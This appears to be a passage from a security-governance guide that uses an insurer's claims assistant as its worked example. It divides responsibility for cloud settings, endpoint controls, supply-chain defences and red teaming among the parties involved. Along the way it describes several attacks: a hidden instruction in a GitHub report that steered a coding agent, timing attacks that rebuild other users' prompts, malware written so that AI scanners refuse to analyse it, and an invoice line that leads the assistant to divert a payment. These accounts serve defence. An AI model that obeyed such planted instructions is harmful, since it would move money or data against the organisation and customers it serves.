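This position has some merit. The project's owner chooses which reports to tag, and the assistant does nothing until a report is tagged. With ordinary software, people generally expect whoever runs a command to accept what it does.

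The IBM researchers reply that consent assumes the user understands what the agent may do and can recognise malicious instructions. Here the link was hidden, so the owner could read the whole page and find nothing wrong. The argument would be weaker if the malicious instruction were in plain view. The owner also had no authority to consent on behalf of the other projects whose files the researchers reached, so tagging the agent couldn't have authorised that part of the damage, even if the owner had been fully informed.

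The developers' case comes from the researchers' account of the review, and the developers might have put it more fully themselves. The second team made a similar assumption, treating its product as a playground and expecting customers to add safeguards before putting an agent into real use. Customers could have added safeguards to their own chatbots, but they couldn't have isolated the containers on someone else's servers.

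GitHub divides responsibility more carefully for its own tool, which writes fixes for security flaws. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI patch* (2026), Marcelo Oliveira, a vice-president at GitHub, accepts that the company is accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests, while customers decide which to merge into their code. This division works for a bad fix because the reviewer can read it before accepting it. It wouldn't have settled the dispute over the other assistant, whose commands ran on the vendor's servers before anyone had a fix to review.

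## Cloud platform and endpoint controls

Cloud servers and laptops need their own controls, because the claims assistant's narrow database account doesn't protect the prompts and logs that the cloud company holds, or limit a second AI tool that a claims handler has installed on her own laptop. Many of these controls already exist, but they stay off until a customer turns them on.

### Defaults in Amazon Bedrock

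If the claims assistant ran on Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service for calling models from several developers, the software firm would hold the account and AWS would be the cloud company.

| Control | What AWS provides | What the customer must do | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation between customers | Separation on its own servers | Ask for evidence, since there is nothing to switch on | Customer relies on a promise |
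| Access to models | Tools for writing access rules | List the models that staff may call | Anyone with broad Bedrock rights can call almost any model |
| Network limits for agents | Private networking | Set up the private network and remove the route to the internet | Agent can reach the whole internet |
| Encryption keys | Encryption with keys that AWS owns | Create and manage its own keys | Stored data is still encrypted, but the customer can't audit the key |
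| Logging of prompts | A logging feature that starts switched off | Switch it on in each region | Bedrock gives the customer no log of prompts and replies |
| Retention of prompts by AWS | A choice of modes | Choose "none" in each region | Each model's own default applies |

AWS's *Data protection* explains how Bedrock keeps model developers away from customers' text. AWS copies each developer's software into an account that AWS staff run and the developer can't enter, so the developer of the assistant's model would never see a medical letter. The software firm would have to ask AWS how Bedrock separates one customer's requests from another's, because the page doesn't describe this.

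This separation can fail. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu et al., 2026) describes how Replicate, a company that hosts models and small AI applications, once put several customers' applications on a shared network by mistake. An attacker with an application there could have tampered with other customers' results or stolen their private models. Those customers had no setting that would have prevented this.

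Amazon Bedrock customers had to enable each model by hand until 15 October 2025. On that date, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025) announced that all serverless models, which customers call without renting a machine, were on by default in AWS's commercial regions. Anthropic's models still require a one-time form. According to AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock*, customers who had relied on the old enabling page to govern access should now write access rules instead.

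AWS recommends a rule that blocks every model except those on a list, because a list of forbidden models goes out of date whenever a new model appears. Without such a rule, a programmer with broad Bedrock rights could switch the claims assistant to a cheaper model that nobody has tested with planted invoices. The software firm owns the rule unless its account belongs to a larger AWS organisation, whose administrators can impose one on every account beneath them.

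### Outgoing traffic and encryption keys

If the software firm also ran its harness on AgentCore, AWS's service for hosting agents, it could choose from four network arrangements. AWS's *Network connectivity patterns for agents deployed on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime* describes them in order of strictness.

| Arrangement | Who can send requests to the agent | Where the agent can send data |
|---|---|---|
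| Default | Anyone on the internet who passes the login check | Anywhere on the internet |
| Private network | The same | Internal systems, plus the internet if the customer leaves a route open |
| Private network and a rule on callers | Only callers from named networks | The same |
| Isolated private network | Only callers from named networks | Internal systems and the AWS services that the customer has connected privately |

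AWS points out that in the second arrangement, the agent's public address stays open to the internet even after the agent joins a private network, until the customer adds the rule on callers.

The default also depends on the tool. AWS's deployment toolkit defaults to public mode, whereas the underlying interface requires the programmer to choose, according to AWS's *NetworkConfiguration*. AWS also publishes an automatic check, described in its documentation for China, that fails any agent in public mode and rates the fault "High". A software firm that accepts the toolkit's default would therefore fail this check. The firm should run the check, and the insurer should ask to see the result.

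An isolated network would stop uploads to an attacker's server but not an email to a dishonest claimant, because the insurer's mail server has to stay reachable.

Encryption needs less attention. AWS encrypts customised models by default with its own keys, and customers can't view those keys or audit their use. AWS's *Encryption of knowledge base resources* describes the same default for the document stores that a model can search. Customers that create their own keys can see when the service uses them, and can make the stored data unreadable by disabling them if the contract ends badly. But the service decrypts data for any authorised request, including one that a hidden instruction caused. An assessor should count customer-managed keys as protection in a dispute with the cloud company or against theft of disks, and not against prompt injection.

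### Logging and retention

A prompt sent to Bedrock can be recorded twice, in the customer's own log and in a copy that AWS keeps for itself. The software firm can get either record wrong without affecting the other.

AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes the customer's log, which contains the full prompt and reply, the model's name and the caller's identity. If all claims handlers share the software firm's account, the log may show only that account, but the firm can tag each request to identify the handler. AWS advises customers never to put sensitive information in tags, so a staff number would be suitable. The log stores anything over 100 KB separately, so a firm that doesn't set up a storage location for it could lose the long scanned letters an investigator would most want to see.

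AWS's *Data retention*, in the edition for its European cloud, defines several modes for AWS's own copy of prompts and replies. In "none", AWS writes neither to lasting storage. In "default", the chosen model's policy applies. In "aws_review", AWS may keep the text, and its staff may read it. New accounts start without a setting, so they follow each model's default. The setting covers one region at a time, so if the software firm starts using a second region for extra capacity, its "none" setting won't apply there.

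Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 work only in "aws_review" mode because Anthropic, their developer, requires human review of their use. AWS keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days and doesn't pass them to Anthropic. If an account is set to "none", a call to either model fails safely with an error. AWS says Anthropic decides which customers may use its models without retention.

The ownership register assigned the no-retention setting to the software firm and the deletion software to the cloud company. For these two models, the model developer can override both. The insurer's head of claims should choose between using a newer model and ensuring that medical letters are not retained, since a programmer could otherwise make this choice while fixing an error message. AWS lets an organisation enforce her decision with a rule that rejects every retention mode except "none".

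The two records also interfere with each other. Bedrock has two interfaces, bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle. A customer that wants to allow review for one project and forbid it for the others has to use bedrock-mantle. AWS captures prompts in the customer's log only on bedrock-runtime, so the software firm would depend entirely on the log its own application writes. A firm that sets retention to "none" but switches on the prompt log still keeps medical letters in its own storage, and somebody has to delete them.

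### Leakage between customers on one server

The timing attack on stored prompts, in which one customer guesses how another's prompt begins, exploits a fault in a shared server. Zhou and colleagues describe a stronger version called PromptPeek, which rebuilds another user's prompt one token at a time by combining the shared store with the server's rules for choosing which request to process next.

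SafeKV is a research design that only the operator can install. It is a compromise between sharing the store and giving each customer a separate one. It checks each piece of a prompt for sensitive content and shares only the pieces it classifies as harmless. On average it defeated more than 94% of timing attacks, and it processed up to 2.66 times as many requests as a server with fully separate stores. The protection depends on the check detecting sensitive content, and nobody has tested the check against an attacker who writes text to fool it. Of the 50 defences in the review by Zhou and colleagues, only SafeKV is aimed at this kind of observer.

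A second leak affects replies on their way to the customer. Many services send a reply token by token, each in its own encrypted packet, and the packet's size reveals the token's length. Weiss and colleagues, whom Zhou and colleagues cite, trained a model to infer replies from these lengths. It reconstructed 29% of the responses from commercial assistants and inferred the topic of 55%. The operator can fix this by padding the packets or grouping tokens. The software firm can also request each reply in one piece, although handlers would wait longer for the first words.

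### Confidential computing

Encryption keys protect stored text, but a server has to decrypt a prompt before the model can process it. Confidential computing limits who can read the text at that moment. The processor blocks access to the memory it is using, even by the machine's administrators, and signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded. The customer checks that statement, a step called attestation, by comparing the software fingerprint it contains with the fingerprint of the expected program.

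The slowdown is small, and the main obstacle is access. Zhou and colleagues point out that a customer can't check the signed statement unless the provider allows it. The customer can reach only the interface, and can't tell from a reply whether the server is protected.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute shows what an operator must provide. It combines attestation with processing that keeps no data afterwards, and Apple publishes the software images that run on the servers. Publication is essential because a customer who can't inspect the program can't tell from its fingerprint whether, for example, it copies every prompt to a log.

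Even a properly attested server can be vulnerable to side channels, which researchers have used to break protected processors. No study in the review tested whether a protected server that shares stored prompts between customers still leaks them through timing. For the claims assistant, the register entry would name the cloud company as owner. The software firm can be the verifier only if the cloud company passes on the signed statements. Otherwise, the evidence is an auditor's report.

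### 972,546 applications on model hubs

Model hubs are websites where people publish models and, increasingly, small applications that run them in a browser. The developer writes the application as a web server, and the hub operates it, often for thousands of strangers at once. Gu and colleagues examined the hubs Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope between September 2024 and December 2025.

The researchers first studied how each hub builds, isolates and authenticates applications, partly by publishing a private test application that ran any command they typed. They then collected the code, container images and descriptions of 972,546 public applications, 938,602 of them on Hugging Face. Their software, Insightor, traced how data flowed through the code and flagged an application if user input could reach a function that runs commands, or if a secret such as a password could reach the log.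 They checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand.

| Finding | Flagged by software | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| User input can run commands on the server | 1,442 | 83 of 300 checked |
| Log reveals the developer's secrets | 936 | 94 of 500 checked |

If the samples are representative, about 400 of the first group and 175 of the second are real. The count of 139,475 applications with a known serious flaw in Gradio, a popular toolkit for building web pages, is based only on version numbers, so many may not be exploitable. The software also found 27 applications with backdoors, one of which had spread when another user copied it.

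The researchers found none of the known faults they looked for in the isolation between applications. Users of the same application, however, were not isolated from one another. Their requests could share a container and a log, and no hub deleted temporary files between sessions.

The hubs were responsible for the most far-reaching faults. Hugging Face showed the button for reading an application's log only to its developer, but its API would issue an access token for any public application's log to any user who requested one. The 936 flagged developers had stored their secrets where the hub told them to, but the secrets could still leak because the code printed them to the log and the hub left the log open. Either the developers or Hugging Face could have prevented this. Hugging Face also let new users take the names of deleted accounts, while tokens issued under the old account stayed valid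 for up to 24 hours. An attacker could register an insurer's name before the insurer did, collect a token and delete the account. If the insurer then took the name, the attacker could use the token to enter its private application until the token expired.

Gu and colleagues divide the duties between three parties.

| Party | Duties |
|---|---|
| Hub | Close logs to ordinary readers and hide secrets in them, make passes revocable, restrict reuse of names, scan applications for harmful code |
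| Application developer | Keep secrets out of code and container images, and use the hub's store or a dedicated one |
| User | Assume that strangers share the application, read the code before entering sensitive data, and make a private copy where needed |

The users' duties are the weakest part of the scheme. A claims handler can't read code, and the researchers note that an attacker can publish clean code while hiding a backdoor in the container image. A private copy keeps other users out but still contains any backdoor. An organisation's security team could check the code and image for its staff, which is a good reason to record the duty under the deploying organisation.

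The hubs' response was mixed. Hugging Face fixed several faults and paid the researchers $2,369, but the open logs were still unfixed when they wrote the paper. The hubs had removed eight of the 27 backdoored applications.

### Agents that run with a staff member's rights

A claims handler installs a desktop agent to help her fill in forms. The agent runs under her login, so an instruction hidden in an invoice can direct it to any file she can open and any website where she is signed in. The database team's limits don't restrict this agent because they apply to the claims assistant's account, which it doesn't use. The second check at login doesn't help either, because she passed it that morning.

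Coding assistants raise the same problem at the software firm. A programmer's laptop may hold credentials for the cloud account, and an assistant with those credentials could switch off the prompt log or change the retention mode. The insurer can't manage the software firm's laptops, so it has to put the requirement in the contract and ask for evidence that the firm meets it.

Under Microsoft's scheme, the customer is responsible for staff devices, so the insurer's security team owns the controls below. However, each control needs something from the tool's vendor.

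| Control | What the insurer's security team does | What the vendor must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Device management | Decides which programs staff can install and sets their options centrally | Options that an administrator can lock, such as a ban on running commands without approval |
| Endpoint detection | Watches for programs that behave like an intruder | A separate identity or label for the agent's actions, and a log of them |
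| Browser extension rules | Allows only approved extensions | A short list of permissions, and notice before an update adds to it |
| Data-loss prevention | Looks for sensitive data leaving the company | A business account whose prompts the insurer can inspect |

Agents disrupt endpoint detection more than other controls. The software records which programs start, what files they open and where they connect, and raises an alert when the pattern resembles an attack. A coding assistant starts command shells, reads hundreds of files and downloads packages, all things an intruder also does. If the security team silences those alerts, it also silences them for an attacker who is steering the assistant. Running the agent in a sandbox or under its own account on the laptop lets the detection software distinguish the agent's activity from the user's, if the vendor supports it.

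A browser extension runs inside the page after the browser has decrypted it, so a writing extension may be able to read every claim on a handler's screen. Device management can limit extensions to an approved list, and it should also cover permissions granted to websites. Hugging Face allowed each embedded application up to 27 browser permissions, including the camera and microphone, and Gu and colleagues found that a permission granted to one application passed to the next without a new prompt. The insurer can block camera access for Hugging Face on all its laptops, but only Hugging Face can reduce the number of permissions it allows applications.

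Data-loss prevention software searches outgoing text for patterns such as policy numbers. It works when a handler pastes a letter into a web page, but not when she connects an online agent to her mailbox, because the letters then travel from the mail provider to the agent's vendor without passing through her laptop. The control for that case is a rule in the insurer's identity system that stops staff from approving such connections themselves.

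### Unapproved AI tools

Staff also use AI tools that nobody at the company has assessed. In the hub study, Gu and colleagues found 9,372 Hugging Face applications whose code writes users' input to a log, most commonly prompts to language models. Sixty-two logged medical information such as patient histories, and 138 logged credentials such as access keys. The researchers inferred the kind of data from the names and labels of the input fields, not from the logs, so the categories are approximate. A handler who pasted a medical letter into one of these applications would have no way of knowing that strangers could read it in the log.

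The insurer's security team can block known AI sites, but it first needs to know how much AI use it is missing. Suppose, with invented figures, that network logs show 90 of 600 employees visiting unapproved AI services in a month, while 240 admit to it in an anonymous questionnaire. The logs then detect 37.5% of users, or fewer if some employees didn't admit it. The rest may be using their own phones or AI features inside products the insurer already buys. The insurer's own count is a better basis for decisions than an industry survey, particularly one paid for by a company that sells monitoring software.

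If the insurer only blocks unapproved tools, staff tend to use them on their phones, where the security team can't see what they do. An approved tool that does the same job gives staff less reason to look elsewhere, and the insurer can negotiate its logs and retention terms. The vendor of an unapproved tool has no contract with the insurer, so it doesn't have to offer either. In the register, the security team owns blocking and detection, and the head of claims is responsible for giving her staff a tool they can use.

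## The supply chain of models, data and software

Even an approved tool like the claims assistant contains work by people the insurer has never dealt with. Its supply chain is everything the tool uses that other parties make, and the routes by which those things arrive. An attacker who can't break into the insurer may find it easier to alter a free package that the software firm installs automatically.

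### What the claims assistant takes from others

The table adds two things to the example: a price list for car parts that the insurer buys from a data vendor, and an address checker that another company offers as a tool server.

| Component | Who can check it | Who can replace it | Who probably learns first of a compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Model developer, and the cloud company for the copy it loads | Software firm, by switching models | Model developer or cloud company |
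| Datasets | Model developer for its training text, insurer for old claims used in fine-tuning | The same party, by retraining | Possibly nobody, until the model behaves oddly |
| Code packages, such as the PDF extractor | Anyone, because the code is public | Software firm | Security companies or other users |
| Retrieval sources, such as the price list | Insurer, by comparing samples with other prices | Insurer | Data vendor, or a handler who notices a strange price |
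| Tool servers, such as the address checker | Its operator, while the software firm sees only descriptions and replies | Software firm | Operator of the server |

The insurer will usually hear of a compromise from someone else. For code packages, so will the software firm.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is a free Python package that gives an application one interface to many companies' models. It often holds the access keys for all of them, which makes it an attractive target. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describe how attackers reached it:

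1. On 1 March, Aqua Security disclosed an attack on Trivy, its free security scanner. It replaced its credentials over a few days instead of all at once, so the attacker may have used an old one to steal the new ones.
2. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy again.
3. LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated process that tests and publishes new versions, ran Trivy as a security check. The project believes this is how the attackers obtained its credentials for PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages.
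4. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7, and soon afterwards 1.82.8.

The malware searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled the project's own. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malware worked even if no program used LiteLLM.

Callum McMahon, a research scientist at the company FutureSearch, raised the alarm after he installed the package and it disrupted his machine. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the project owner's account then closed the public warning as "not planned", while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the owner's account. A software firm that relied on the project's own page for warnings would have been misled.

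PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports more than 119,000 downloads and an exposure of 2 hours 32 minutes, with the first report coming after 1 hour 19 minutes. LiteLLM says the versions were live for about 40 minutes. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, all versions together would reach only 68,000 installs in 40 minutes, so PyPI's longer figure fits the download count better.

PyPI quarantined the releases, and the LiteLLM team worked with it to delete them by 16:00 UTC. The team also replaced the maintainers' credentials, paused new releases, hired Google's security firm Mandiant to investigate, and published a clean version by 30 March.

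The number of victims is less certain, because one company's build system can download the same package many times a day. The headline figure in SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) is a reconstruction by the security firm CloudSEK, which says it needs independent verification. At least one company, a start-up called Mercor that recruits specialists to train AI models, has confirmed an attack through LiteLLM. Infobae's *Hackers roban datos de voz y reconocimiento facial en startup de reclutamiento* (2026) reports that Mercor had not confirmed whether the attackers took users' data.

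LiteLLM suffered another attack in October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces it to a master key that the company accidentally published in May. Staff removed the file containing the key but never revoked the key itself, and the attacker used it to take over the project's code repositories. The malicious version of LiteLLM stayed on PyPI for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times.

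In March, LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the program with everything it needs) was safe because it used fixed versions. Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that malicious copies reached Docker as well in October. An assessor who had accepted "we use the official image" as evidence in the spring would have needed to check again.

### What each control proves

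| Control | What it proves | What it leaves open | Who does it for the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions with fingerprints | Each build uses the same files as the last | Whether those files were safe to begin with | Software firm |
| Signature | The file comes unchanged from whoever used the key | Whether the code behaves well, or a thief used the key | Publisher signs, software firm checks |
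| Provenance record | Which source code and build service produced the file | Whether someone tampered with either | Build service records, software firm checks |
| Component inventory | What the system contains | Whether any of it is safe | Software firm |
| Safe format for weights | Loading the file runs no hidden code | What the model has learned | Whoever hosts the model |
| Scan | The scanner found nothing it recognises | New or disguised malware | Software firm |
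| Tool server vetting | How the server behaved on the day of the check | Later changes | Software firm, with the insurer's approval |

**Fixed versions.** If a build asks for a package without naming a version, the installer fetches the newest one. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs in March named no version. Naming the version helps, but a lock file is better because it also records a hash of each package, which changes if anyone alters the file. A full lock file also covers the packages that other packages depend on. LiteLLM warned that some users had received the malware through agent frameworks and tool servers that asked for LiteLLM without naming a version.

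PyPI also recommends a waiting period, in which the installer refuses any release less than, say, three days old. This would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM releases on PyPI in March and October. The waiting period works partly because other people install the release first and one of them notices a problem. It also delays urgent repairs, so some update tools skip it for security fixes.

**Signatures and provenance.** To sign a package, the publisher computes its hash and signs the hash with a private key. The user's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. A provenance record adds a statement, signed by the build service, of which source code and workflow produced the package.

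A signature shows origin, not good behaviour, and attackers demonstrated this in May 2026 against TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from the project that defines the main security levels for software builds, explains the attack:

1. The attacker proposed a change to the project, and a badly configured workflow ran the attacker's code with the project's own rights.
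2. That code planted files in a cache that the project's workflows share.
3. The genuine release process loaded the planted files, which took a publishing token from memory and uploaded 84 malicious package files.

The provenance records on those files were valid and named the right repository and workflow, so a user who checked them would have found nothing wrong. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reported that the files carried SLSA Level 3 provenance, which requires the build service to isolate builds from each other and keep signing keys out of the builds' reach. SLSA says the service didn't meet that level. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but it names three specific isolation rules that the attack broke.

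The worm spread to packages from the model developer Mistral AI and from Guardrails AI, which makes software for checking what goes into and comes out of models. A filter that a software firm installs as a mitigation can therefore be an attacker's way in. The attack also compromised two employee devices at OpenAI and exposed credentials stored in code repositories, according to Paganini's *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (2026). OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the company found no evidence of access to user data but replaced the certificates that identify its Mac applications as genuine and told users to update.

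Two other checks could have caught the TanStack files. The workflow runs that published them had failed, so an alert on publications from failed runs would have flagged them within minutes. The second check compares published packages with copies that independent "rebuilders" compile from the public source on their own servers, where a poisoned cache has no effect. Neither check would expose malicious code that the project's reviewers had accepted.

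A software bill of materials lists every package in a program, and ideally the build generates it automatically. In March, a firm with such a list could see at once whether it ran LiteLLM 1.82.7, while other firms had to search their build logs, for which users contributed scripts. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets, but a software firm that uses a hosted model can record little more than its name and version. Google therefore makes customers responsible for inventories of models and data only if they store models themselves.

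Many older weight files use pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads the file. Safetensors, the usual replacement, stores only the numbers and their layout. The choice of format matters if the insurer hosts open weights, but a safetensors file can still contain a model that someone has trained to approve inflated claims.

**Scanners.** Malware authors try to evade scanners. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud 'Hades' variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* describes malware that hid its starting point in compiled code, where a search of the readable files would miss it. The malware also began with a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons, apparently so that an AI scanner would refuse to analyse the rest. Socket, the security company that found it, notes that conventional scanning methods still work on it. As LiteLLM discovered, a scanner is also a third-party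 package, so the software firm should run it separately from the job that holds its publishing keys.

### Vetting a tool server

Attackers also publish counterfeits. One of the Hades packages was called "langchain-core-mcp", a name that suggests an add-on for LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. The software firm can vet a tool server in five steps:

1. Find the server through its publisher's own site, and confirm the exact name.
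2. Read the tool descriptions that the server sends. They enter the model's prompt, so an attacker could hide instructions in them.
3. Install it from a lock file, and run it in a sandbox that can reach only the addresses it needs.
4. Give it its own credential with the narrowest possible rights.
5. Save a copy of the descriptions, and have the harness stop using the server if they change until someone has reviewed them.

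The third step is impossible for the address checker, because another company runs it and can change the program at any time without a visible sign. The software firm can still send only the address, without a name or claim number. That is enough for the check and would reveal little if the server were compromised. The insurer should approve each remote server, because these servers receive its customers' data.

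### What developers of AI projects report

In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied the security problems that developers discuss in public. They started from models on Hugging Face that had at least one like and one download, followed links to the matching GitHub projects, and collected about 2.2 million discussions. Only about 1% contained an obvious security keyword, so they trained a small language model on posts they had labelled by hand, and it identified 312,868 security discussions, or 14%. They read a sample of 753 and sorted what they found into 32 issues and 24 solutions under four themes.

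| Theme | Typical issue | Mentions of issues | Mentions of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | Unsafe loading of pickle files | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and ecosystem | Outdated packages with known flaws | 339 | 289 |
| Model | Model produces malicious code | 164 | 33 |
| Data | Model reveals training data | 77 | 6 |

The same type of fix often accompanied different types of problem. Of the fixes to logins and permissions, 60% accompanied problems with external services, but fixes to dependencies were spread more widely, with 28% accompanying insecure packages and 25% accompanying incompatible software. In one case, developers used an ordinary input check to defend against altered images meant to deceive a model.

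To fix problems with models, developers mostly proposed rewording prompts or filtering text. The researchers take this as a sign that developers treat the model as a black box and work around its flaws. This is probably largely because a developer who uses someone else's model often can't retrain it. Solutions are therefore scarce partly because the models' owners are missing from the discussion.

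The study defines security broadly enough to include accidental crashes. The largest single group of issues, with 325 mentions, concerns software that fails because its parts are incompatible, which many assessors wouldn't count as security. Without this group, system and software issues still lead with 620 mentions. The classifier is a weaker point, because the researchers tested it on only 100 posts, 18 of them about security, and 13.3% of the posts they later checked by hand were false alarms. They removed those before the analysis, so the themes are more reliable than the total of 312,868. The study also covers only open-source projects, so a company that fixes its flaws in private would not appear in it.

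Only 320 of the discussions cited an entry in the official catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A firm that watches only that catalogue will miss much of what other developers already know about a package.

### Maintainers who owe the user nothing

Suppose two volunteers maintain the PDF package. Open-source licences typically disclaim any warranty, and the volunteers have never heard of the insurer. They can change the public version, but no contract obliges them to, and they could stop maintaining it at any time. Naming them in the register as the accountable party would record a commitment they never made.

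The mitigation therefore belongs to the software firm, which chose the package and decides which version runs and what that version can access. The firm can also keep its own repaired copy, pay the volunteers for a fix, or use another package. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty of due diligence supports the same conclusion.

Even a well-known publisher's software can be compromised. On 17 November 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of Microsoft's free toolkit for building agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the second appeared after PyPI had quarantined the first, and that none of the security companies' reports explains how the attacker got publishing rights.

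Adopters can't do this job thoroughly, which weakens the argument. An ordinary application may contain hundreds of packages, and a small firm will not read them all. It can limit the damage instead. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder, quoted in Help Net Security, recommends installing from an internal store of approved versions, deleting each build environment after use, issuing credentials that expire within an hour, and blocking outgoing connections to unapproved addresses. For the claims assistant, the software firm could run the PDF package in a container with no network connection and no credentials. A malicious version then couldn't steal the database password. It could still falsify an invoice's text, but the handler might catch that when checking the original.

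### The case for making hubs do more

Others would put more of the burden on registries and code platforms, because one measure there protects everyone. When PyPI quarantined LiteLLM, it stopped new installs for all users, however careful they were. GitHub's design also contributed to the TanStack attack. The project had misconfigured its workflow, but GitHub shared the cache between workflows, and according to SLSA, a service with isolated builds would have blocked that route. Only a hub can fix faults in its own access rules, such as Hugging Face's open application logs, for all its users.

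Hubs could go further by making a waiting period the default, or by requiring isolated builds for the most popular packages. They can also act faster. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) reports that PyPI quarantined the first malicious version of Microsoft's package after 31 minutes and removed the second after about eight, and estimates about 150 downloads. Two incidents are too few to show a trend, and Microsoft's package has far fewer users than LiteLLM, but shorter exposure limits the harm whatever adopters do.

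Platforms differ in how much security they can afford. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and can pay for better isolation. The non-profit Python Software Foundation runs PyPI, where users create 700 to 800 new projects a day. An outside funder, Alpha Omega, supports the foundation's two security specialists, and their account of the LiteLLM attack ends with an appeal for donations. Companies that depend on PyPI and want it to do more could start by helping to fund it.

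A hub's operators also can't know that the PDF package sits next to the password for an insurer's customer database. Hubs should own quarantine and build isolation, because nobody else can provide them for everyone. The software firm should remain accountable for the versions it installs and for what they can reach, because even 31 minutes is long enough for an automated build to install a malicious package.

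## Red teaming and the owners of its findings

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it with permission. When a supplier writes "red-teamed in June", an assessor has to find out what the testers attacked. They may have tested the model, the application, the platform, or the insurer's ability to notice and respond to an attack.

### Four kinds of test

| Test | Who can commission it | Access the testers need | What it cannot show |
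|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model developer | The model, with and without the filters around it | What the assistant's tools would let an attacker do |
| Application | Software firm, or the insurer if its contract allows | A copy of the assistant with invented customers, and ideally the code | Whether the cloud company keeps its customers apart |
| Platform | Cloud company | Servers, internal network and at least two customer accounts | Whether the assistant obeys a hidden instruction |
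| Detection and response | Insurer | Real logs and real staff, with a few managers who know about the test | How often an attack would get in |

Customers can attack a model through its public interface if the terms of use allow it, but they can't always tell whether the model or a filter refused. The developer can switch the filters off and test the model alone. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company tests hacking ability without the filters and monitoring in its released products, to measure the underlying model. Results from such tests can overstate what an attacker could do with the finished product, so an assessor should ask whether the safeguards were on.

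An application test can miss a fault because the model behaves well. If the model ignores every planted invoice, the testers may never learn that the database account can open all the insurer's records. They can avoid this by sending requests straight to the tool server, as though the model had followed the invoice's instructions.

The software firm can do a small part of a platform test itself by opening two accounts and checking whether one can reach the other's data. It needs the cloud company's written permission to go further, because other customers use the same servers.

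A test of detection and response can assume that the attack worked. The testing company could use the assistant's account to open 200 fake records at 11 p.m., and the insurer could time how long it takes someone to notice.

CoSAI has no adversarial test for the enterprise. The tabletop exercises it recommends come closest, but they don't show whether an alert would have gone off. For fully autonomous agents, it also recommends red team exercises at least quarterly to test the limits on the agent's decisions.

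### From a finding to a fix

Suppose the testing company hides a line in a garage's repair invoice. The assistant proposes a payment for the right amount under the garage's name, but to a different account number. The handler compares the name and the amount with the original invoice and approves the payment. The finding becomes work in five steps:

1. **Reproduce it.** The tester saves the file, the date, the model version, the prompt and the settings, then runs the same file many times.
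2. **Trace the attack path.** The logs show the false number entering with the invoice text, reappearing in the model's payment request and passing through the harness unchanged.
3. **Choose where to break it.** The assessor lists every step at which software or a person could have refused.
4. **Assign an owner and a date.** The head of claims decides whether the payment tool stays on until then.
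5. **Retest.** Someone other than the owner repeats the attack with new wording, and the software firm reruns the saved file on every new version.

Reproducing a finding takes more care than with ordinary software because, as Kressel and colleagues note, AI systems often don't behave the same way twice. If the attack works in 9 of 50 runs, its success rate is about 18%. A programmer who tries the file ten times has about a 14% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.82^10) and might close the finding as a false alarm.

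How to retest depends on the fix. If the model developer has retrained the model and the attack fails in all 50 retests, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. If the software firm has added a rule to the harness, the tester can bypass the model and submit a payment with a wrong account number directly to the harness. A few such attempts can show whether the rule works.

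The owner may also reject the finding. The developers of the GitHub assistant did so, arguing that its users had consented to whatever it did. Before testing starts, an assessment should name the person who will settle such disputes. For the claims assistant, that would be the head of claims.

### One finding and three possible owners

The model developer, the software firm and the insurer could each stop the diverted payment. The times and costs in the table are invented.

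| Fix | Owner | Time needed | Cost to the insurer | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to ignore such instructions | Model developer | Next version, date unknown | Retesting only | New wording, or a later version that does worse |
| Harness takes account numbers from the insurer's list of garages, never from the model | Software firm | Two weeks | €12,000 | A programmer rewrites that part of the code |
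| Handler phones the garage to confirm the account number before approving | Insurer (claims department) | Same day | 40 calls a day at five minutes each | Handlers get tired of calling |
| Payment system pays garages only at accounts on the list | Insurer (finance department) | Three months | €30,000 | Someone switches the rule off |

The calls take 200 minutes a day. At €40 an hour, that costs about €133 a day, or €2,700 in a month of 20 working days. The software firm's fix would pay for itself in about four and a half months, and it wouldn't depend on handlers staying alert.

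The insurer should start the calls at once and order the harness change the same week. It also needs the payment rule if enough fraud bypasses the assistant, since that rule would also catch a forged invoice that a handler typed in by hand. Both software fixes rely on the list of garages, so the finance department has to own that list and the assistant must not be able to edit it. Otherwise, an attacker will target the list.

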